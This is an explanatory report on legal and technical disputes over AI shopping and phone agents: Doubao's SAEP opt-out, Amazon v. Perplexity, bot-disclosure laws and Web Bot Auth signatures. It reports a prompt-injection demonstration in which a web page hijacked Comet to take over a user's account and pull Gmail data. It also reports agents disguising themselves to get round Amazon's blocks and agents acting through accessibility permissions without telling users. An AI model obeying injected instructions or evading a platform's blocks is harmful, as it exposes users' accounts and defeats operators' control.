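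Alipay refuses to let Doubao read its screens, but its own agent reads merchants' screens by default, so it can hardly object to screen reading itself. The cases differ in that merchants chose to build inside Alipay and accepted its terms, whereas Alipay never agreed to anything with ByteDance.

Meituan has refused Doubao but joined Xiaowei, so it evidently accepts some agents. With Xiaowei, Meituan can decide in advance which functions to offer. WeChat is also working with five phone makers on letting their assistants send it requests, which would require both WeChat and the user to agree.

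### The dispute over double authorisation

The first argument for double authorisation, the rule that an agent needs the app's consent as well as the user's, is security. An attacker who hijacks a single app can normally reach only what that app can, but one who hijacks an assistant in the operating system can reach nearly everything on the phone. According to Sacks, critics of the first phone called its agent a burglar with "god's fingertips".

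Liability is also unsettled. 央视新闻's *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026) points out that nobody has yet worked out who must pay if malicious software takes over an authorised agent or the agent leaks private data. Until that changes, refusing the agent is the cautious choice, because an app that admits it could end up compensating customers for another company's mistake.

Apps also have money at stake, because an agent may skip their advertisements and see what its user pays elsewhere. 央视新闻 says apps are reluctant to let another company's AI control their customer relationships, data and traffic without a deal in return. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the Doubao phone had taken a bite of "someone else's cake" and might want the whole thing.

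Opponents of double authorisation argue that the agent is only a tool. Yan quotes several of them and no supporters. Ge Jiangqiu, a law professor at Fudan University, says the legal effects of an agent's actions belong to its user, whatever technical method the agent uses. On this view, WeChat has no more authority over Doubao than over a friend who types a message for someone with a broken arm. Wu Peicheng of Zhejiang University adds that requiring permission from every app would restrict users and make agents much more expensive to develop.

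Zhai Wei, a competition-law scholar at East China University of Political Science and Law, argues that people have rights over their own data, including a right to move it between services. If they do, a platform should not be able to block competitors by withholding its own permission. This is the opposition's best point, because Tencent decides whether Doubao may use WeChat and also offers its own agent there. A firm in that position could refuse a competitor to protect its own product and call the refusal a security measure.

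The data argument goes too far, though. China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people ask for their data to be transferred to another company, if the request meets the internet regulator's conditions. Pressing "Buy" in a shopping app does not transfer data. And a WeChat conversation includes messages from other people, who have not authorised anything. Similarly, an agent that plays a game for one person can spoil the match for the others.

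Ge's argument also leaves users responsible for their agents' mistakes. If every action counts as the user's own, the shop knows whom to charge, but a user whose agent orders forty melons by mistake has to pay for them unless the agent's maker accepts responsibility.

The way the apps refused suggests that security was only part of their motive. SAEP would have let a company block only its payment pages. Tencent instead refused access to nearly all its products, including music and office software, where a wrong tap would usually do little harm. A complete refusal is simpler, and it makes sense for a company that doubts ByteDance would enforce a partial one, but there is no obvious security reason to stop an assistant from playing a song.

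### What Chinese rules say

On the day the first phone went on sale, an industry body called the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee published security guidelines for agents. Lv and colleagues report that the guidelines prohibit an agent from getting past an app's verification measures by imitating a user. The guidelines are not law. Solving a CAPTCHA or making taps look more human to avoid detection would go against them, but they don't clearly forbid an agent from tapping openly in an app that has no verification measures.

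Chinese courts have already required a platform's consent in disputes over APIs. In 2016 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled against Maimai, a professional networking app that had collected Weibo users' information. The court held that a company collecting user data through an open API needs three authorisations: the user must allow the platform to share the data, the platform must allow the company to collect it, and the user must allow the company to use it. Supporters of double authorisation can cite this ruling, but it concerned a company collecting data for its own service. An agent that orders dinner for its user is in a different position. Whether the law treats its access as the user's or the developer's is also at issue in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

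Platforms can also cite the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025. It forbids a business to use improper means, such as fraud or getting round technical protections, to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. An agent that reads prices from Taobao after Taobao has blocked it might break this rule. The rule is harder to apply to placing an order, because it is about obtaining data.

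Sacks heard from people in the Chinese industry that regulators wanted to see how the phone worked in practice before deciding how to intervene. 央视新闻, the state broadcaster's news service, was fairly sympathetic to both sides in October 2026. It quoted Zheng Senwen, a senior engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, who said a common format for declarations makes it easier to negotiate with so many apps. Zheng also said a company's proposal needs guidance from the authorities before it can become an industry standard.

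### Why refusals work on this phone

Taobao can refuse Doubao without having to recognise it among its visitors. It tells ByteDance once, and the assistant and the phone's system then enforce the refusal. A user can't override it by giving Doubao more permissions. This is much more reliable than a CAPTCHA or a behavioural detector, because the software that inserts the taps also withholds them.

Several commentators compare SAEP with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner doesn't want search engines to collect. The owner can't make a crawler obey that file. Doubao obeys SAEP because ByteDance chose to build the restriction, for good commercial reasons. The first phone had shown that WeChat could log people out, and few people in China would buy a phone that can't run WeChat. A small app has the same right to refuse under SAEP, but its developer could never have forced ByteDance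 to offer that right.

The protocol places obligations on the assistant but not on the apps. From September 24, Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* logged out owners of the new phone with a warning about the device, and briefly banned some of them. Doubao was not yet operating games from other companies, and ByteDance said it had done nothing in this one. 极客公园 reports that the warning appeared in journalists' tests even with screen automation switched off. Tencent's rules forbid unauthorised software in its games, but the cause of the warnings was still unconfirmed in mid-October. If the game was reacting to the phone itself, it shut people out because of the agent even when they played entirely by hand.

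ByteDance's refusal list covers two phones, the M153 and the NaviX Ultra. A Chinese study of six other phones with AI agents, described by Sacks, found that the agents used accessibility permissions to read and operate apps without telling the user. Some left the permission on after finishing a task. Taobao's refusal does not stop those agents or cloud agents. To exclude them, Taobao would need each provider's cooperation, a rule in each operating system, or its own means of detection.

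ByteDance also wrote the rules and can change them, as it did for financial apps. Banks had no say in December 2025 if they wanted to keep the assistant out, and they still appear to have none if they want to let it in. ByteDance's own apps were open to Doubao from the first day. When Taobao refuses the assistant, users can still shop by voice through Doubao's own shopping service, so some refusals may bring ByteDance customers.

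## Amazon v. Perplexity

Taobao could keep Doubao out of its app by telling ByteDance to stop it. Amazon made a similar demand of Perplexity, whose agent shops in customers' Amazon accounts, and Perplexity refused. Amazon tried to block the agent and then sued. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Perplexity had probably not broken the main US anti-hacking law, because the customer is the one who enters Amazon's computers. Amazon has since relied more on its contract with those customers.

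### How Comet places an order

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed in support of Perplexity, divides the product into three parts: the browser, which runs on the customer's computer; the Assistant, which works inside the browser; and the AI models that direct the Assistant from Perplexity's servers.

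The usual agent loop is therefore split between the customer's computer and Perplexity's servers. If a customer asks for a pack of AA batteries, the Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions such as "add this pack to the basket". The Assistant carries these out in the browser. Only the browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon, and EFF says the customer's password stays on the customer's device.

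Amazon therefore receives requests from a logged-in customer's home computer. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Comet also sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome. Perplexity declined to use a different string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

### From a request to a lawsuit

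In a letter titled *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) wrote that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which risked making returns difficult. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had settled on terms.

In early August 2025 Amazon noticed the Assistant in its store and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon added a technical block. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a new version of Comet within 24 hours that got around the block. Amazon complained again in September and sent the letter on October 31, with a deadline of November 3.

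Amazon sued the next day. It argued that Perplexity was trespassing even if it used "code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying a smaller company to block innovation.

### What counts as unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) dates from 1986, when Congress was worried about people breaking into other people's computers. It is a criminal law, but victims can also sue under it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law-firm summary, lists what Amazon had to show under the provision at issue. The defendant must have:

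- intentionally accessed a computer
- done so without authorisation, or gone beyond the authorisation it had
- obtained information as a result
- obtained it from a "protected computer", which in practice covers almost any computer connected to the internet
- caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year

The Act doesn't define "access" or "without authorization", so courts have had to work out what they mean on the web.

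Amazon relied most on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that combined people's accounts from several social networks. With its users' permission, it sent promotional messages through Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. The court held Power Ventures liable, so a user's permission was not enough once the platform had refused. The result is close to China's double authorisation.

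In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act more narrowly. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his improper purpose, because he had not entered a part of the system that was closed to him. It described the test as whether the gates are "up or down".

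The Ninth Circuit applied that idea in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court held that the Act's ban on access without authorisation doesn't apply to pages that anyone can open, because they have no gate. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the trial court later found hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on its conduct.

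None of these cases depended on who was doing the accessing. *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial-court decision, came closer to that question. BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to a user's computer, and the judge held that this was not accessing Facebook's servers.

In an older case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), Ticketmaster won an injunction, mainly on copyright and contract grounds, against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy seats in bulk. In a blog post by McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman says the facts remain unclear, but he understands that the brokers ran the software themselves while RMG relayed their requests through many IP addresses to avoid blocks. The case suggests that a supplier can be liable for what its customers do with its software, even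 if not under the CFAA.

### The March injunction

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco followed *Power Ventures*. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (Jones Day, 2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems with customers' permission but without Amazon's authorisation, after Amazon told it to stop. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) notes that she still considered the question close.

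The judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is under way. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

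### Who enters Amazon's computers

Perplexity argued on appeal that its own computers had never entered Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address.

Amazon replied at the June hearing with a thought experiment, transcribed in Educated Guesswork's technical blog post *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*. If someone cuts the connection between Perplexity and the customer's computer, nothing more goes into the basket, even though the customer is still sitting there. Amazon's lawyer concluded that the customer could not be the only one accessing the store.

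On August 4 a three-judge panel unanimously rejected that argument and vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion begins by explaining that the customer's browser contacts Amazon, while "Perplexity itself does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers".

The judges then held that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's servers through the Assistant, because receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to access. The customer accessed the servers, with the Assistant's help. Legally, the Assistant did not access them either, because the Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

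*Power Ventures* did not change the result. In that case, Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. The court mostly discussed authorisation and assumed, without much analysis, that the company had accessed Facebook's servers.

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access was a crime, the customers who asked for it might be criminally liable for helping. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but the judges still asked which person had accessed the computers or caused the access.

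The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. It considered the claim that the Assistant might choose the wrong price or product too abstract, and Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the alleged security risks, according to HaystackID, a legal-technology company. The panel wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

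### What the ruling leaves open

The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its anti-hacking claims on the evidence so far. A trial could produce different evidence, and appeals courts in other parts of the country don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

Because the panel found no access by Perplexity, it did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains. It also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as interfering with another company's property. The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

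The panel also left open the possibility of a different result if a provider had more control over its agent. An agent that decides to visit Amazon after a request as vague as "keep the house stocked" would be a harder case than one told to buy a particular product there, because the provider's software would have chosen the shop, even though the customer chose the agent.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, and the case continued before Judge Chesney.

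On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint. It accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. No court has ruled on that accusation. The August decision depends heavily on how Comet communicates with Amazon, so new evidence on that point could revive the anti-hacking claims. But Constantin writes that Amazon is now relying on contract law instead.

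### The same order from a cloud agent

Suppose the customer asks for the same batteries, but the agent works in a browser on its provider's servers. The customer logs in to Amazon through that remote browser. The provider's machine then holds the session cookie, requests the product pages and sends the order. The customer's laptop shows the progress but never contacts Amazon.

The customer gives the same instruction and receives the same batteries, but the provider's computers now communicate directly with Amazon's. This arrangement is much closer to *Power Ventures* and lacks the fact that the August ruling treated as decisive.

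| Arrangement | Computer that contacts Amazon | Where the AI model runs | Likely effect of the August ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | The customer's | Perplexity's servers | Protects the provider, on the evidence so far |
| Browser with a built-in model | The customer's | The customer's computer | Protects the provider at least as well |
| Cloud agent | The provider's | The provider's servers | May not protect the provider |
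| Provider using the customer's computer as a relay for its own tasks | The customer's | The provider's servers, if it uses a model at all | Unclear, because the provider is in control |

A court could still treat a cloud agent's customer as the one who accesses Amazon, on the theory that the customer has only rented a computer. Goldman mentions a copyright case about the cable company Cablevision, which recorded programmes on its own machines when its customers pressed a button. The court held that the customers made the copies. Even if a court decided that a cloud provider had accessed Amazon, Amazon would still have to prove the other elements of its claim under the Act.

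Educated Guesswork doubts that the location of the model should matter so much. Perplexity could ship a smaller model inside Comet, and the Assistant would keep working when Amazon's lawyer cut the connection, but Amazon would probably be no happier with it. A provider can also closely control software on a customer's computer through updates, or send it commands unrelated to the customer's request, so traffic coming from that computer doesn't prove that the customer chose it.

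The ruling gives providers a legal reason to run their agents on customers' own devices, where shops find the agents hardest to recognise. This may also be better for privacy, if the customer's cookies and passwords never leave the device.

Meta's agent Muse, by contrast, runs in a virtual machine on Meta's servers. Amazon blocked Muse from its store on September 20, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, so Amazon must have recognised it some other way, possibly by the addresses of Meta's machines. Amazon also said Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because they go into secure storage.

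The August ruling offers Meta less protection than Perplexity, but Amazon was able to stop Muse, at least at first, without a court order.

### The case for letting Amazon refuse

Amazon's best argument is that agents should disclose themselves. It told Perplexity what it required, and Amazon says Perplexity disguised the agent and then worked around the block. Amazon says it can't discuss problems with an agent's provider, or restrict an agent that harms customers, if it can't tell which visits come from the agent. It also had to pay people to trace Comet's traffic, and again after each change. Goldman, who sees problems on both sides, asks why the law shouldn't support a preference that Amazon had stated so clearly.

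The charge that Comet impersonated Chrome is weaker on its own. Educated Guesswork points out that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave often send Chrome's user-agent string too, because many sites work badly with browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's own string includes the names of Mozilla and Safari for similar historical reasons. But those browsers were trying to make pages display properly, whereas Perplexity kept using Chrome's string after Amazon had asked it to label the agent.

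Amazon is also worried about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a page so that an AI model follows them. Researchers at Brave showed that if a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page containing such instructions, an attacker could take over the user's Perplexity account and extract email from Gmail. A similar attack on an Amazon customer could order goods for the attacker or post fake reviews. Educated Guesswork replies that ordinary browser flaws can do as much damage, and that Amazon doesn't sue browser makers over them. But browser makers can usually fix a specific flaw, whereas nobody yet has a complete defence against prompt injection.

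Amazon's third concern is the shopping experience. Kaba says that Comet may miss the best price and doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way, which could save a trip. Customers who dislike this can stop using Comet, so it is a weak reason to prevent customers from using it. Amazon also sells advertising in its search results and has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, so it benefits commercially if customers don't use a competitor's agent.

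Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared the company to a restaurant, saying that food-delivery apps respect a restaurant's decision not to take part and that shopping agents should do the same. The comparison is fair for a service that advertises Amazon's products and takes orders in its own name, as Perplexity did in 2024. It is less convincing for Comet, which uses the customer's own account to place an order the customer could have placed by hand.

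### The case for the customer's choice

Perplexity's supporters were mostly concerned about the law Amazon had chosen. EFF argues in its brief that if a developer can commit a crime by supplying a browser that a website doesn't like, websites could also forbid password managers and screen readers. It describes a 2020 letter in which Facebook threatened the makers of the Friendly Social Browser under anti-hacking laws because their product changed how Facebook looked. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined the brief.

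The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, were worried about journalists and researchers. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which they filed with the ACLU's Northern California affiliate, says that automated tools are often the only way to investigate large platforms. ProPublica investigated Amazon in 2016 with software that imitated a shopper without a Prime subscription, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. A company under investigation would have an obvious reason to withhold permission.

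But most of that research involves public pages, and *hiQ* already protects it to some extent. EFF argues that the same reasoning covers Comet, since anyone can view most of Amazon's product pages without logging in. The search for batteries doesn't require a login, but checking out and viewing a customer's past orders do. A court could have limited Amazon's claim to software that acts inside accounts after Amazon has clearly refused it access. Even that narrower rule would threaten password managers and screen readers, which also work inside people's accounts.

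The argument about competition is stronger. Companies, including Southwest Airlines in 2004, have used the CFAA against comparison-shopping tools for decades. An agent that ignores sponsored products and checks other shops could save its user money, and Amazon would have reason to object even if the agent posed no security risk. Under Amazon's reading of the Act, a judge would not have to ask whether a company refused access to protect security or to limit competition.

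These arguments explain why the anti-hacking law is poorly suited to this dispute, but they don't establish that a customer has a right to send an agent into Amazon's store. The August ruling didn't create that right either, so Amazon can keep trying to block Comet, and Perplexity can keep trying to avoid the block.

### What the terms of service can do

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for instance through the user-agent string, and allow them only on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). On this reading, labelling itself would make Comet easier to block without giving it access to the checkout. Unlike Europe's banks, Amazon doesn't have to admit software that identifies itself.

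eBay's rule is about permission more than labels. Since February 2026 its user agreement has barred "buy-for-me" agents, and other AI-driven tools that try to place orders without human review, unless eBay has approved them. An agent that finds a camera and then leaves the purchase to its user may therefore be treated differently from one that buys the camera itself, though eBay's general ban on automated access could still catch both.

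Customers agree to these terms when they open an account, which makes them the easiest party to hold to the terms. When Muse visited Amazon, its users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon can suspend or close an account without going to court. For someone who depends on Amazon for household goods, that could be a heavy penalty for one order of batteries. Amazon would also lose a paying customer, which limits how often it will want to do this.

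Amazon has even less reason to sue its customers. In a contract case, it would normally have to show that the breach lost it money, and an agent that buys batteries at full price has given Amazon a sale. HaystackID reports that Mike Masnick of the site Techdirt compared such suits to the recording industry's lawsuits against its own listeners. A customer who uses an agent in their own account probably does not violate the CFAA, since *Van Buren* suggests that breaking a rule about how to use a system is different from entering a closed part of it. But the August ruling did not settle this, and Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon could bring CFAA claims against customers.

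Perplexity is harder to reach through the terms because it isn't a party to its users' agreements with Amazon. Amazon has several ways to try:

- **Perplexity's own promises.** If Perplexity accepted Amazon's terms when it used its own accounts in 2024, Amazon could claim that it broke them. Amazon could also rely on Perplexity's alleged agreement that year to keep its agents out. In the RMG case, the court held that a software supplier had probably accepted Ticketmaster's terms by using its site.
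- **Interference with a contract.** Amazon could argue that Perplexity knowingly caused customers to break their agreements. Amazon's letter would help to show that Perplexity knew about the terms, but Amazon would also need to prove that it suffered harm.
- **Trespass to chattels.** This is an old claim for meddling with someone's property, which courts have extended to computers. California's Supreme Court held in 2003 that the owner must show damage to the computer or its operation. A few extra page views would hardly count, though a very large number of agents might slow the site down.

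If courts strictly enforce terms like Amazon's, other software will be affected as well as agents. Educated Guesswork describes a hypothetical site that bans ad blockers in its terms and then sues a browser maker for including one. Goldman worries that people could run into legal trouble just by visiting sites without checking the terms first. Few customers read an online shop's terms, and even fewer will reread them before asking an assistant to buy something.

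Amazon would also have difficulty proving that a customer broke the rule. It would have to show that an agent placed the order, but it told the court that it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a person's. The best evidence would be the customer's request and the record of the agent's clicks. HaystackID points out that part of that record may be on the provider's servers. If Amazon sued only the customer, it might need a subpoena to get that part, and the provider might already have deleted it.

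## Requiring agents to identify themselves

Amazon wanted Perplexity to label Comet's visits, and Perplexity refused. Such a label is a form of agent disclosure, in which an agent tells a platform or a person that it is software and who it belongs to. Several laws already require AI systems to disclose themselves, but most of them protect people who might mistake a program for a human and don't help a shop that wants to know which of its visitors are programs.

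A rule requiring agents to identify themselves may satisfy one party and do nothing for others. When an agent haggles over a second-hand camera on a marketplace, the seller may want to know that no person is writing the messages. The marketplace wants to know which visits come from the agent, so that it can count, limit or refuse them. A regulator wants to know which company runs the agent, so that it can investigate complaints.

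### What the law requires

California's bot-disclosure law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead a person in the state about its artificial identity in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated account where none, or almost none, of the actions are the result of a person, so an agent may fall outside the definition if its owner also uses the account.

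Newer state laws and bills on chatbots commonly require operators to tell users they are dealing with AI (Gluck and Fryc, *Common Chatbot Provisions*, 2026). Washington's version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Buckley.

Most of Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Its first duty requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI by the time of the first interaction, unless it is obvious. DLA Piper (2026) counts AI agents among these systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The EU postponed only some duties. For example, providers of older systems had until December 2 to start marking AI-generated content, according to CMS.

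An agent that emails a hotel's receptionist would probably have to identify itself as an AI under Article 50. If it books a room through the hotel's website, it interacts with a server, and the article doesn't appear to require any disclosure to the hotel.

Two American bills would require disclosure to websites. New York's legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act on June 5, 2026, but it was still awaiting the governor's signature on October 13. It would protect news sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in the state. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9934A* (2026) defines "crawler" to include AI agents. A crawler would have to state its name, version and company in its user-agent string, and disclose every possible use of the content. ZwillGen doubts that all this information can fit in a user-agent string. Operators would break the law only if an undisclosed crawler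 burdened the news source or caused it economic harm. Penalties would be up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), would apply to every website. It would prohibit undisclosed bots that are likely to burden a site's technical or commercial operation. It would also prohibit intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI. The second prohibition doesn't require any harm, so it could apply to a computer-use agent that sends Chrome's user-agent string to avoid recognition.

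The FTC could seek up to $53,000 per violation. The first prohibition also covers anyone who "directs" an undisclosed bot, which might include the user who gives an agent its task. The bill doesn't authorise the FTC to write regulations, so courts would have to decide what counts as adequate disclosure. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version in November with the support of 131 organisations, according to Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* (2026).

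Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July, would require agent providers to register with the FTC and accept duties to act in their users' interests, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In return, large platforms would have to admit registered agents on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms". Similarly, European banks must admit licensed firms that present a certificate.

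| Rule | Who must receive the disclosure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | A person | In force |
| Washington's chatbot law | A person | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50, first duty | A person | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
| New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act | A news source | Passed, but unsigned on October 13, 2026 |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Any website or online service | Before Congress |
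| AI AGENT Act | The FTC and large platforms | Before a Senate committee |
| PSD2, the EU payments directive | A regulator and the bank | In force |

### Names and addresses

Websites have long relied on names that visiting programs choose for themselves. A site's robots.txt file, for example, can set rules for a specific crawler by name. Calvano (2025) found in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, in July 2025.

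Crawlers can ignore robots.txt. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed it in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells websites a paywall for bots. Robots.txt also suits crawlers better than agents acting for a user. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI removed a commitment to follow robots.txt in December 2025 from its documentation for ChatGPT-User, the name it uses for visits that users request.

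The user-agent string has the same weakness, because any program can send any string. Its two uses also conflict. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) point out that an agent may have reason to present itself as Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, so that pages display properly, but also to let sites distinguish it from other visitors.

A match with a published list of IP addresses is stronger evidence of identity. Google publishes the addresses of its search crawler, and an impostor can't easily receive a site's replies at one of them. But many agents run on rented cloud machines, whose addresses belong to the cloud company and may pass from one customer to another. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive. An agent on a customer's laptop uses the customer's home connection, which no provider could sensibly list.

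### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth replaces the unverified name with a cryptographic signature. It applies RFC 9421, a finished internet standard for signing web requests, to automated traffic. Under Meunier and Major's draft, an agent looking for AA batteries in a shop would sign a request like this:

1. The provider creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a directory, a file at a standard location on its own website. Each key has an identifier computed from the key itself.
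2. The agent's software selects the fields that the signature will cover. They must include the shop's domain, either alone or within the full address of the page, and the location of the provider's directory.
3. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time, the key's identifier and a label for the protocol. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours.
4. It arranges the covered fields and these details in a fixed order and signs the resulting text with the private key. It then sends the signature with the request, along with the list of covered fields.
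5. The shop's server checks the expiry time and looks up the public key. It fetches the directory if it doesn't already have a current copy.
6. The server rebuilds the text from the request it received and uses the public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed a covered field, the check fails.
7. The shop decides whether to admit, limit or block the agent.

The choice of signed fields matters when an agent spends money. If the signature covers only the shop's domain, anyone who obtains it can reuse it on any page of the shop until it expires. The contents of an order normally travel in the body of the request. The signature doesn't protect the body unless the software adds a digest, a short code computed from it. Without a digest, someone who can alter the request could change an order from one pack of batteries to forty, and the signature would still be valid.

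Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes a stricter signature for shopping. It covers the domain and the page, expires after an hour, and includes a random number that lets the shop detect reuse.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from the named directory signed the covered fields. If the directory is on OpenAI's website and OpenAI has kept its key safe, the shop can conclude that OpenAI signed the request. The shop can then give OpenAI's agents their own rate limit, which it can't do reliably with a user-agent string.

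The signature doesn't prove that the agent will behave well or that the customer asked for batteries. Meunier and Major leave authorisation and delegation out of their protocol. Anyone can register a domain, publish a key and start signing. A provider that loses one site's trust can start again under a new domain. A bank certificate proves more, because a regulator has checked the firm that holds it.

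The name in the signature may not be the agent provider's either. In the "signed agents" scheme that Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes, the infrastructure or remote browsing platform signs the requests. A shop might therefore learn which company rented out the browser without learning whose agent was using it. An IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let providers publish an agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate alongside its keys. Providers could also use the card to publish the details that New York's bill requires.

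The protocol has no quick way to cancel a stolen key. The provider can remove the key from its directory, but a shop that saved a copy of the directory may keep accepting the key until that copy expires. In the draft's sample directory, that takes up to a day.

Ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, so the shop can't tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is a person or an agent that hasn't identified itself. To find such agents, the shop still needs the behavioural clues that researchers have used to detect agents without their cooperation.

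### Agents in the user's own browser

Signing is easiest for a cloud agent, because the provider can keep its private key on its own machines. If the provider put the same key in a browser it distributed, any customer could extract the key and sign requests as the provider.

The provider could instead sign each request on its servers, but it would have to receive details of every request, and the extra step would take time. It could also give each customer's browser a separate key, but Meunier and Major warn that keys tied to individual people let sites track them around the web.

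The browser would also have to separate the agent's requests from the user's. If the agent clicks "Add to basket" and the user then opens another product, both requests come from the same browser and carry the same session cookie. The browser can record who made each click, but a page may keep sending requests for minutes afterwards, including some that neither the agent nor the user caused. With an open-source agent, the user could turn the signing off.

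The AI AGENT Act avoids much of this difficulty by requiring a separate interface for agents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control the user's browser and act as the user. A provider like Perplexity could therefore register and use the new interface, or stay in the browser and rely on the Ninth Circuit's August ruling.

### Who signs and who checks

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests as of the end of 2025. It also found that most of the agents don't disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI.

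Particle.news' *MIT Index Finds AI Agents Proliferating With High Autonomy* reports that 21 of the 30 agents surveyed did not disclose that they were automated, and seven published stable user-agent strings or address ranges. The survey relied on public information, so it may have missed disclosures that companies didn't document. It also predates Muse and Dots.

Cloudflare is the most prominent company that checks signatures, which it does for the websites it protects. It also requires signed agents to comply with its own policy. According to Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*, an Amazon employee co-wrote the draft for publishing details about agents. Amazon therefore has a way to recognise agents it could admit to its store, but its terms still bar them from the checkout.

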